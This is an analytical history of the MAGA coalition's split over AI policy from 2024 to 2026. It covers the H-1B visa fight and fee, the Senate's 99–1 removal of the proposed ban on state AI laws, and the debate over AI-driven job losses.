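# The MAGA split over AI: the tech right against the national populists, December 2024 to December 2026

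## The two camps and the H-1B visa dispute of December 2024

Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election with the support of his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement and, for the first time, the open backing of many Silicon Valley investors. The investors wanted artificial intelligence (AI) built fast, under light federal rules. Much of the older movement distrusted the companies that would build it and worried about what those companies would do to American workers. The two groups first fought in public in December 2024, a few weeks before Trump took office, over visas for foreign engineers. AI became part of the dispute mainly because Trump had just picked Sriram Krishnan, the man at the centre of it, as an adviser on AI.

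### Who belongs to each camp

The newcomers are investors, founders and allied officials whom journalists call the tech right. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him the next month. They wanted Trump to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. They also wanted friendlier treatment of cryptocurrency and no tax on unrealised capital gains. Their main ally on AI in the Senate is Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee.

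The national populists prioritized American workers, immigration limits and curbs on large technology companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, speaks for them daily on his *War Room* podcast. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, had spent years attacking Google and Facebook, and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was one of the movement's best-known House members. The populists wanted mass deportations and tariffs from Trump, and many also wanted less legal immigration.

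The labels fit only loosely. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, the businessmen who led the defence of the visa, fit the tech right on immigration, but Musk had warned for years that AI could be dangerous and had backed a California AI safety bill in August 2024. Cruz is a conventional free-market conservative who was in the Senate long before people in Silicon Valley took an interest in Trump. Trump had encouraged both sides. In 2020 he suspended the entry of most new H-1B workers. In June 2024, on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, he promised a green card (permanent residence) to every foreigner who graduates from an American college, though his campaign soon narrowed the promise.

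The tech right got the White House jobs that mattered most for AI. In early December 2024 Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar", and on December 22 he named Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, senior policy adviser on AI.

Both men have since left. Sacks was a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work in any 12 months, and Bose reported for Reuters that he said in March 2026 he had reached the end of his time. He had overseen the loosening of Biden's limits on AI chip shipments to China. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Trump had just appointed the council's first members, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). The Daily Signal, a conservative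 news site, listed Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among them, so the tech right kept its access despite losing an office.

Krishnan announced his own exit that June without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) credited him with shaping the administration's AI action plan and reported that he would start an outside institution for AI policy. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, his national intelligence chief, as AI czar. Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). Clayton, a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first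 term, is hard to place in either camp.

### How the visa works

The H-1B is a temporary visa for foreigners in skilled occupations, and most go to people in computing jobs. It dates from 1990, and Bloomberg's *How Trump's H-1B Overhaul Is Changing US Skilled Immigration* (2026) describes it as one of a series of programs that addressed specific labour shortages. Only an employer can apply, and it must promise to pay at least the "prevailing wage" for that occupation and place. The employer registers the worker with the government in March. If the government selects the registration, the employer files a full petition, and the job can start in October.

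The law allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year and another 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees from American universities. A visa lasts three years and can be extended to six. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap. Other employers have asked for more visas than the law allows every year for more than a decade, so the government allocates them by lottery. In 2024 the lottery was purely random, so a junior software tester had the same odds as a leading AI researcher.

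Most employers can hire an H-1B worker without first looking for an American. Only firms that rely heavily on H-1B workers have to look, and they are exempt if they pay the worker at least $60,000 a year. The prevailing wage can also be well below typical local pay, because the Labor Department sets four levels and the lowest is at about the 17th percentile for the occupation in that area. Critics of the program base much of their case on these two rules.

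### The quarrel

Krishnan, who was born in India, had said little about the H-1B, but in November 2024 he had urged Musk on X to remove the country caps on green cards. The caps limit people born in any one country to 7 percent of each year's employment-based green cards, so Indian engineers on H-1B visas can wait decades for one.

On December 23, the day after the appointment, the far-right activist Laura Loomer found that post and called the choice "deeply disturbing". She objected partly because Trump had run on restricting immigration and was hiring someone who wanted more of it. Much of the rest of her complaint was hostility to Indians. She wrote that white Europeans had built the country, and she called Indian immigrants "third world invaders". Other accounts posted similar attacks. Sacks answered that Krishnan wanted to end the per-country limits and had never asked for an end to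 all limits, but this made little difference because people were by then arguing about the H-1B.

Musk took up the defence on Christmas Day, writing that there was a permanent shortage of excellent engineers and comparing the country to a sports team that should recruit the best players wherever they come from. Ramaswamy, who was to run Trump's government-efficiency project with Musk, went further the next day. In a long post, he blamed American culture, saying it had "venerated mediocrity over excellence" by celebrating the prom queen and the athlete over the mathematics champion. This probably did the visa's defenders more harm than anything Loomer wrote, because it sounded like a judgement on the people who had just elected Trump, while Musk had argued about a scarce skill. Nikki Haley, the daughter of Indian immigrants, replied that there was nothing wrong with American workers or American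 culture.

The dispute then grew more hostile. Loomer and several other critics lost their paid verification on X and accused Musk of censoring them. Musk said that he and many of the people who built his companies were in America because of the H-1B. He told one critic in obscene terms that he would "go to war" over the visa. Bannon called the program a scam from top to bottom and demanded its abolition.

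Trump temporarily settled the dispute on December 28 by telling the *New York Post* that he had always liked the visas and had used them many times on his own properties. His companies had mostly used visas for seasonal workers instead. Musk then partly conceded. He called the program broken and proposed raising the minimum salary and adding a yearly charge, so that hiring from abroad would cost significantly more than hiring at home.

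In January 2025 Bannon told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he would have Musk run out of Trump's circle by inauguration day. Musk stayed until the end of May, then broke with Trump over a budget bill. Bannon promptly called for an investigation of Musk's immigration status and for his deportation. The feud had started over visas and had very little to do with AI, but it left each camp distrustful of the other.

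### Shortage or displacement

Supporters of the visa argue that an adequate engineer can't replace a very good one. A company that cannot hire the specialist it needs may drop the project or do the work in Toronto or Bangalore, and then the Americans who would have worked with that specialist lose too. Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, found that multinational firms that ran into H-1B limits did hire more people at their foreign affiliates, mainly in India, China and Canada.

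Critics of the H-1B visa argue that it weakens workers' bargaining power. A worker whose right to stay depends on a sponsor is in a weak position to ask for a raise, and an employer that may lawfully pay a 17th-percentile local wage has a reason to prefer that worker. In *H-1B Visas and Prevailing Wage Levels* (2020), Daniel Costa and Ron Hira found that the government had certified 60 percent of H-1B jobs at the two lowest wage levels, both below the local median. Critics also point to firms such as Disney, which in 2015 had technology staff in Florida train the contractors who replaced them.

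Trump made the fullest official version of this case in a September 2026 executive order, *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (White House, 2026). He put the pay gap between H-1B workers and comparable Americans at $9,000, rising to $20,000 in the industries that depend on the visa. He also wrote that technology employers had laid off between 800,000 and 1.3 million American employees since 2022 while requesting H-1B visas for hundreds of thousands of workers. The layoff figure is weak evidence because it combines layoffs across a whole sector over about five years. It cannot show how often the same employer replaced a laid-off American with an H-1B worker, or how many of the jobs were cut for unrelated reasons.

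The order is more persuasive on outsourcing firms, which place teams of H-1B workers at client companies and later move much of the work abroad. According to the order, the six largest submitted over 25,000 registrations for fiscal year 2026. Employers submitted about 344,000 in total that year, so the six firms accounted for roughly 7 percent, a large share for so few firms, though other employers submitted most of the registrations.

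The two sides were largely describing different people. Musk said he meant the top 0.1 percent of engineers, while Bannon meant contractors who take over help desks. The visa lottery picks at random, so it admits both kinds of worker, and neither man's description fits the 85,000 as a whole.

### What the lottery studies found

Economists can use the H-1B lottery to measure how the visas affect hiring and pay. Among firms that apply, those that win and those that lose differ on average only by luck, so any later gap between them comes from the visa. Comparing firms that hire H-1B workers with firms that do not reveals little, because growing companies hire more of everyone.

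Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, used the H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 and matched the entrants to tax records and patents. Winning a visa raised a firm's total employment moderately at most. If a firm gains an H-1B worker and its headcount hardly changes, that worker has taken the place of someone else the firm would have employed. They also found some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits at the winning firms, and no significant rise in patents. These findings are close to what the populists would predict.

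Parag Mahajan, Nicolas Morales and colleagues (2024) found more favorable results in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, which used Census Bureau records linking workers to employers to study the April 2007 lottery, the first large one. Firms that won hired more college-educated immigrants, grew, and were more likely to survive, with the strongest effects among small and highly productive firms. The researchers found no net loss of jobs for college-educated Americans at the winning firms, although some groups of existing staff did better than others.

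Some of the disagreement comes from differences in who entered the lottery. In the earlier years, the government took petitions in order of arrival and held a lottery only among those that arrived on the day the quota filled. Doran and his co-authors therefore studied a small set of late applicants, and their estimates are less precise. In April 2007, petitions far exceeded the quota within two days, so nearly everyone seeking an ordinary visa entered the lottery.

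The two teams also measured displacement among different groups. The "other workers" in the tax data are everyone else on the payroll, including immigrants, while Mahajan and colleagues could look at native-born graduates separately. A firm that loses the lottery may well hire another foreigner, such as a recent graduate on a student visa. Both findings can then be right, because an H-1B worker would have displaced that foreigner rather than an American.

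Neither study measures effects beyond the firm. If winners grow by taking business from rivals, or if a larger supply of programmers lowers programmers' pay everywhere, a comparison of winners with losers will miss it. In *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the US* (2017), John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales used a model of the 1990s technology boom to estimate the wider effect. They estimated that with immigration held at its 1994 level, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001, while workers in complementary jobs and buyers of technology would have been worse off. So the program probably lowers some American programmers' pay, but abolishing it would hurt other Americans. The evidence gives more reason to care about which firms get the visas than about the total number, and random selection is a poor way to choose those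 firms. The lotteries studied also took place almost twenty years ago, so the findings may not apply to today's market for programmers.

### From the $100,000 fee to the 2026 rules

Trump sided with the visa's defenders in December 2024, but nine months later he gave the populists most of the policy they wanted. On September 19, 2025, he signed the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), a proclamation that opens by accusing employers of having "deliberately exploited" the program to replace Americans with cheaper labour. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) explains that new petitions required a $100,000 payment from September 21. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 until then.

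Like Musk's remedy, the $100,000 fee made foreign hiring more expensive, but he had never suggested an amount that high. The fee comes to about $16,700 a year if spread over the six years a visa can last, or about $33,300 a year over three. The administration estimated the pay gap at $9,000 to $20,000, so the fee would wipe out most or all of the saving from hiring a cheaper foreign worker. Employers that saved nothing by hiring foreign workers would owe the same fee.

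The proclamation had wide exemptions, however. It applied to workers outside the country and allowed exceptions for individuals or whole companies. It spared foreigners already in the United States on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B recipients (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). By late February 2026, about 70 employers had paid the fee on 85 applications, according to court filings cited in Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026). The fee therefore acted as a barrier and raised very little money.

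Trump's own view had not settled. In November 2025 the Fox News host Laura Ingraham told him that the country already had plenty of talented people. "No, you don't," he replied, arguing that a company could not take people off an unemployment line and have them make missiles. The populists were furious. Within days Greene announced a bill to end the H-1B, with a temporary exception for 10,000 medical workers a year. Trump withdrew his support from her that week, in a quarrel more about the Jeffrey Epstein files than visas, and she left Congress in January 2026.

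A judge in Washington had already rejected a challenge to the fee by the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, when Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled against the fee on June 8, 2026, in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. Sorokin held that the fee was a tax that Congress had never authorised. The administration argues that the president may restrict the entry of foreigners whose arrival would harm the country, and that courts should have little say over his decision. In July a federal appeals court in Boston refused to pause Sorokin's order while it considers the appeal. All three judges on that panel were Democratic appointees, and the Supreme Court may rule differently if the case gets there.

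In August the administration turned to regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes making the charge permanent at $103,265. The department says the money would recover part of the cost of running the immigration system, a rationale presumably chosen with the tax ruling in mind. Unlike the proclamation, the proposal covers every petition that counts against the annual cap, so as drafted it would reach the foreign graduates of American universities whom the proclamation spared. This would matter much more to technology companies than the original fee. A separate rule that month added up to $4,500 to the cost of extending a worker's stay or transferring staff from abroad.

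The proclamation was due to lapse in September 2026. On September 18 Trump renewed it under the same title, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2026), and signed the executive order on abuses of the program. The renewal runs to September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026), and the order calls for closer scrutiny of employers that lay off Americans while using the visa.

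Trump justified the extension with a 92 percent fall in registrations by outsourcing firms, a figure reported in WBAP's *H-1B Outsourcing Registrations Take A 92% Hit* (2026). A fall that large suggests that the policy affected the firms its supporters most wanted to target. The fee may not be the only cause, since the administration was also tightening the vetting of applicants and changing the selection process to favour better-paid workers. The longer decline in demand has other causes. Registrations fell from 794,000 in 2023 to about 344,000 in 2025, but employers filed that year's registrations in March, six months before the fee existed, and a 2024 rule had already stopped companies from entering the same worker several times to improve the odds.

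In *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anderson (2026) pointed out that Trump had renewed a fee that a court had already blocked. Whether the government can collect it depends on the appeals. Reuters reported in August that the permanent version of the fee could be final by the end of 2026.

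## The ban on state AI laws and its 99–1 defeat, May to July 2025

In May 2025 the two camps fought again, this time over AI itself. Congress had never passed a general law on AI, so most American rules for it came from the states. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing those state rules into Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Both sides called the ban "the moratorium", although it would have paused state AI laws, not AI development.

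Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Early in 2025, the new administration asked for comments on its AI plans, and the industry took up the broader idea of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all requested it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. But OpenAI and Google wanted a national framework to go with it, and the House bill had none. An unnamed tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the bill's ban on state AI laws came more from Andreessen Horowitz than from the largest companies, which had feared that such a sweeping request would look greedy.

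### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on May 11, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The clause, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any computational process, even ordinary statistical modelling, whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. The ban would therefore have applied to laws on software that ranks job applicants or screens tenants, as well as laws on chatbots.

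The exemptions were narrow. A state could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and it could keep a law whose main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, as long as that law put no special requirements or fees on AI systems. So a state could prosecute someone under a criminal ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, but it could not enforce a civil rule such as Utah's requirement that companies tell customers when they are dealing with an AI.

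The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan (2025), *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it. On June 3 she wrote on X that she had not known the bill contained the ban on state AI laws and would have voted no if she had. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and promised to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it. Given the one-vote margin, her no would have defeated the whole bill unless party leaders had found another vote. Also on June 3, Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, complained on the Senate floor that the ban sat nearly 300 pages into the bill (Merkley (2025), *AI Civil Rights Act*, Congressional Record).

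### Cruz's version and the broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule everything in it must bear directly on the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. A flat ban on state laws would probably have failed that test.

Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His June 5 text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states grants to extend internet access, and made states eligible only if they paused their AI rules, as Roll Call (2025) reported. The parliamentarian accepted this on June 21, though even Vice President JD Vance had expected her to strike it. Cruz's staff also renamed the ban a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), though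 it would still last ten years.

The two parties then argued about how much money a state could lose. The new $500 million came to about $10 million a state, but the government had already committed $42.45 billion in BEAD grants. The June text let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that broke the pause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Cruz's office said the condition applied only to the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, said he was holding the whole $42 billion hostage. She seems to have had a point, because the parliamentarian reopened her review on June 26 and Cruz changed the wording. Under the revised text, a state risked its existing grant only if it accepted some of the new money.

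The revision made the pause voluntary and poorly suited to its purpose. Supporters mainly wanted to stop California, New York and Colorado from regulating AI. Obsolete pointed out that Montana and New York were due similar BEAD grants, worth 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. New York could turn down the extra money at almost no cost. The states most tempted to accept it were poor, rural and mostly Republican, and were less likely to regulate AI anyway.

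### One set of rules or fifty

Supporters of the ban argued that a company selling the same AI model nationwide had to satisfy every state's law, and the number of laws was growing quickly. Nearly 100 were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) reported that Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Palmer Luckey of the defence company Anduril had warned that this "patchwork" would slow American firms in a race with China. Supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write a single national law.

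Supporters of the pause often argued that startups, unlike Google, can't pay lawyers to track fifty legislatures. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry" in an endorsement that Cruz's staff included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Club for Growth and Americans for Prosperity, all old free-market groups, also backed the pause, so the tech right had much of the traditional Republican establishment on its side on this issue.

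Supporters of the ban often said that state laws conflicted, which was an exaggeration. When Obsolete's reporter asked for two state laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that favoured the ban, answered that states used 57 definitions of AI. He gave no example of a true contradiction. Colorado requires employers to keep hiring data that California seems to let people delete, but California's law makes an exception for records that another law requires. The complaint about cost is reasonable, because even a company that can satisfy all 57 definitions has to pay someone to check which ones apply. The size of that cost is unclear, and the startup group's statement gave no figure.

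The argument that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China is weaker. China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and its companies had still narrowed the American lead. In June 2025 Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams. China's progress makes it hard to argue that regulation as such loses the race, but it doesn't settle the matter, because China's rules are national and the American worry was about having fifty sets of them.

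### Preempting something with nothing

Congress has often overridden state law. When it did so for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, it replaced the state rules with a national one. In 2025 it had no national AI rule to offer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who became a main supporter of the ban, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a federal one.

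Supporters of the ban replied that Congress would use the time to legislate, but its record on privacy gave little reason to believe this. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and by 2025 Congress still had not passed a national one. A ban would also have weakened the pressure on Congress, since companies that no longer feared state laws would have had less reason to want a federal one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had worked at Google, called the ban's ten years "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News.

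Many Republicans objected on grounds of states' rights, arguing that states should try out different rules and Congress should later choose the best. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was defending her state's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices and likenesses. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, counted more than two dozen states that had adopted AI safeguards within a year.

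The child safety argument reached the widest audience. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas told Adams (2025), in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, that "we simply cannot wait 10 years" to ban AI child pornography. The House text exempted criminal bans of that kind, but it would have blocked civil claims and design rules for products that children use.

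The populists also distrusted the companies. Many conservatives believed that social media firms had silenced them during the pandemic and around elections, and they saw no reason to free the same industry from the only laws that bound it. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the conservative Article III Project, called the ban an "AI amnesty". Bannon said he objected to "completely unregulated AI" controlled by a few men, including Elon Musk and David Sacks, and not to AI itself. The same resentment had appeared in the visa quarrel. It was now accompanied by warnings about job losses, which soon became a separate argument.

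### The last days

Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already asked Congress to reject the House version, calling it "sweeping and wholly destructive", StateScoop reported. Opposition among Republican senators grew in the last week of June. On June 24, Josh Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast to get the ban out of the bill. Two days later, Blackburn gave John Thune, the majority leader, a letter asking him to remove it. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly signed the letter too.

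On June 27 Sanders and 16 other Republican governors (2025) wrote to Thune and to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. They praised the rest of the bill but asked them to remove the ban, complaining that Congress was "burying" it without a public debate. The governors of Alabama, Idaho and Georgia were among those who signed, which made the opposition difficult to dismiss as Californian.

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, images and voices. A law was exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn said she was pleased. She hoped Cruz would now help her Kids Online Safety Act through his committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. With her vote, the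 ban seemed likely to pass.

Just before ten that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the new text's exemption would probably fail to protect the laws it listed. They noted that a comma separated the condition about burden from the last item in the list, which suggested that the condition applied to every item. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. They expected that companies would be able to sue to settle the question. The earlier text had exempted generally applicable laws without this condition, so the change could also have endangered general laws on data protection or facial recognition.

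The R Street Institute defended the compromise in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that the deal kept a broad exemption for general laws and simply named a few examples. LawAI's reading is more convincing for the ELVIS Act, which is hard to describe as a general law. Even if R Street was right, Blackburn had given up her opposition in return for wording that Tennessee might have had to defend in court.

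*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's report for *The Verge*, gives the fullest account of Monday. At eight in the morning, Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Davis said the compromise was worse than the original. It halved the length of the pause, but LawAI's analysis of the exemptions gave his claim some support. He and Bannon spent the day urging listeners to contact their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts, an average of 90 per senator. Bannon also called Blackburn to tell her that his audience would support her if she dropped the deal. Meanwhile, advocacy groups were sending the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders.

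Around six in the evening, Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had withdrawn her support. She confirmed it two hours later, saying that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". By nine, she and Cantwell had filed an amendment to delete the whole provision, and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, soon signed on.

Trump could still have saved the ban. He had reportedly approved the five-year version over the weekend, and lobbyists expected him to issue a statement at about one in the morning that would give Republicans a reason to keep backing it, but he said nothing. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, against pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State*, 2025).

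Cruz conceded on the Senate floor just after 4 a.m. on July 1, saying that China and "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased. The Senate voted between 4:09 and 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against striking it.

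### What the 99 votes measure

Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution. Others supported the populists' claim to the credit. Republican aides and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, and the lobbyists had no obvious reason to flatter the people who had just beaten them. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had lobbied against the ban over AI risks, also said the two men's account was largely accurate.

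The size of the vote is poor evidence for the claim, however. It mainly shows how quickly senators will abandon a lost position when the president gives them no reason to defend it. Cruz had written the provision and still believed in it when he voted to remove it. Once 51 senators opposed the ban, a Republican who voted to keep it could not have saved it and would have given a future election opponent material for an ad about siding with Big Tech against children. Most of the other votes that night followed party lines, and the next one, on wind and solar power, failed 47 to 53.

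The support each side had before the 99–1 vote, when the outcome was still close, mattered more than the final tally. Democrats held 47 seats and nearly all opposed the ban, so opponents needed four Republicans. Hawley, Paul and Blackburn brought them only to a tie, which defeats an amendment, and Collins, who is no populist, was the fourth. Among other Republicans, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had opposed the earlier version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), and Rick Scott of Florida and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had expressed concerns. The populists therefore supplied at most a few of the votes needed, and Democrats supplied nearly all the rest.

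Blackburn's spokeswoman disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to change her mind. Blackburn had opposed the ban for weeks before *War Room* spent Monday covering it, and she had accepted the compromise only because she thought it protected children and musicians. LawAI's analysis undercut that belief on Sunday night, before Davis phoned Bannon. Child-safety groups, Republican governors and many House Republicans were also telling her that the deal was inadequate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. Bannon's offer of support probably made it easier for her to leave the deal quickly, but he is less likely to have given her the reason to leave.

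Republican leaders also had little to gain from a long fight. The full bill passed the Senate at noon that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. The House approved the final version on July 3 by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy. Greene had promised to vote no if the ban survived, and Trump wanted to sign the bill by July 4. The ban divided his party and endangered his tax cuts, which gave him a reason to stay quiet regardless of Davis's texts.

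Trump's silence is still the best argument for the populists' influence, because Davis could reach him directly and most other opponents could not. But the evidence for it is Davis's own account, and Trump had not come to agree with the populists. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that by late November he was openly asking Congress to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill.

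The winning side also agreed on very little beyond the vote. It ranged from Bannon and the Heritage Foundation to labour unions and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer, an AI newsletter, judged the result a victory for opponents of the tech industry more than for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and guessed that a ban limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed. That guess can't be tested, but it fits Blackburn's readiness to accept the pause once she believed children and artists were safe.

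Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the ban. That same week Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee where the clause began, said he would look for another way to override state AI laws.

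## The argument over AI and jobs, from May 2025

On May 28, 2025, six days after the House passed the ban on state AI laws, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the populists a new argument. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment, then a little over 4 percent, to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The article gave no calculation behind these numbers. Amodei also suggested that the government collect a tax of perhaps 3 percent on what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and redistribute the money.

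Steve Bannon took up the warning at once. He told War Room listeners that the country had to get ahead of the problem or face "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30", according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act*. He expected AI job losses to be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Charlie Kirk, who ran the conservative youth group Turning Point USA, agreed. But he thought the losses would fall mostly on college-educated Democrats and that people who work with their hands would probably be spared.

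### The populist case

On September 4, 2025, Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering of the nationalist right, that the country had 3.5 million truckers and even more people who drive for companies such as Uber. He said self-driving vehicles would put them all out of work "near instantly", and that workers in factories, fast-food restaurants and banks would be next. AI's supporters promised new jobs, but he asked what those would be: "Sweeping floors at a data center?"

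Hawley gave no evidence for that speed. Even if driverless trucks worked perfectly, companies would need years to replace their fleets. His moral argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. He said that a man without work cannot support a family or be independent, and so is not free. A government cheque would not solve that problem, so Amodei's tax would not satisfy Hawley.

He therefore wanted to keep some work for people even if machines could do it more cheaply. "Most jobs should be reserved for humans," he said, and only humans should drive, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also wanted new safety and liability rules, and a requirement that companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He did not discuss the possible drawbacks of his driving rule, such as higher freight prices or deaths that safer vehicles might prevent.

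Other speakers went much further. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called AI developers "traitors to our nation" and urged a holy war against them. Later that day he confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, who had just compared tech founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that AI companies "explicitly want mass unemployment" and planned to support everyone with a universal basic income, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025). That charge doesn't fit Amodei well, because he was warning about mass unemployment, though he did expect the government to redistribute some of the industry's gains.

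Miller made a better argument in his own talk. AI companies say they are trying to build systems that can do anything a capable person can. If they succeed, Miller said, those systems will also learn any newly created job faster than people can retrain for it.

By January 2026 Bannon was arguing that fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason for Trump's decline among Generation Z. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026), which reported his argument, also reported a 42-point fall in Trump's approval among those voters over a year, but gave no evidence linking the fall to AI. Joe Allen, a *War Room* contributor and critic of the technology, conceded in the same article that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs, but he expected drastic losses if it kept improving.

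### The tech right's reply

In June 2023, two years before Amodei's warning, Marc Andreessen published an essay rejecting the general argument that machines destroy jobs. He called it the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistake of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, he argued that when machines let companies produce more with less labour, prices fall, customers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire people to make those things.

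His firm published a longer version in May 2026, *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026). George pointed out that farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. He added that about a million bookkeepers lost their jobs to the spreadsheet, while the country gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. George accepted that AI would eliminate some jobs and that the transition could be painful, and he supported retraining. He rejected the claim that AI would cause permanent unemployment across the economy.

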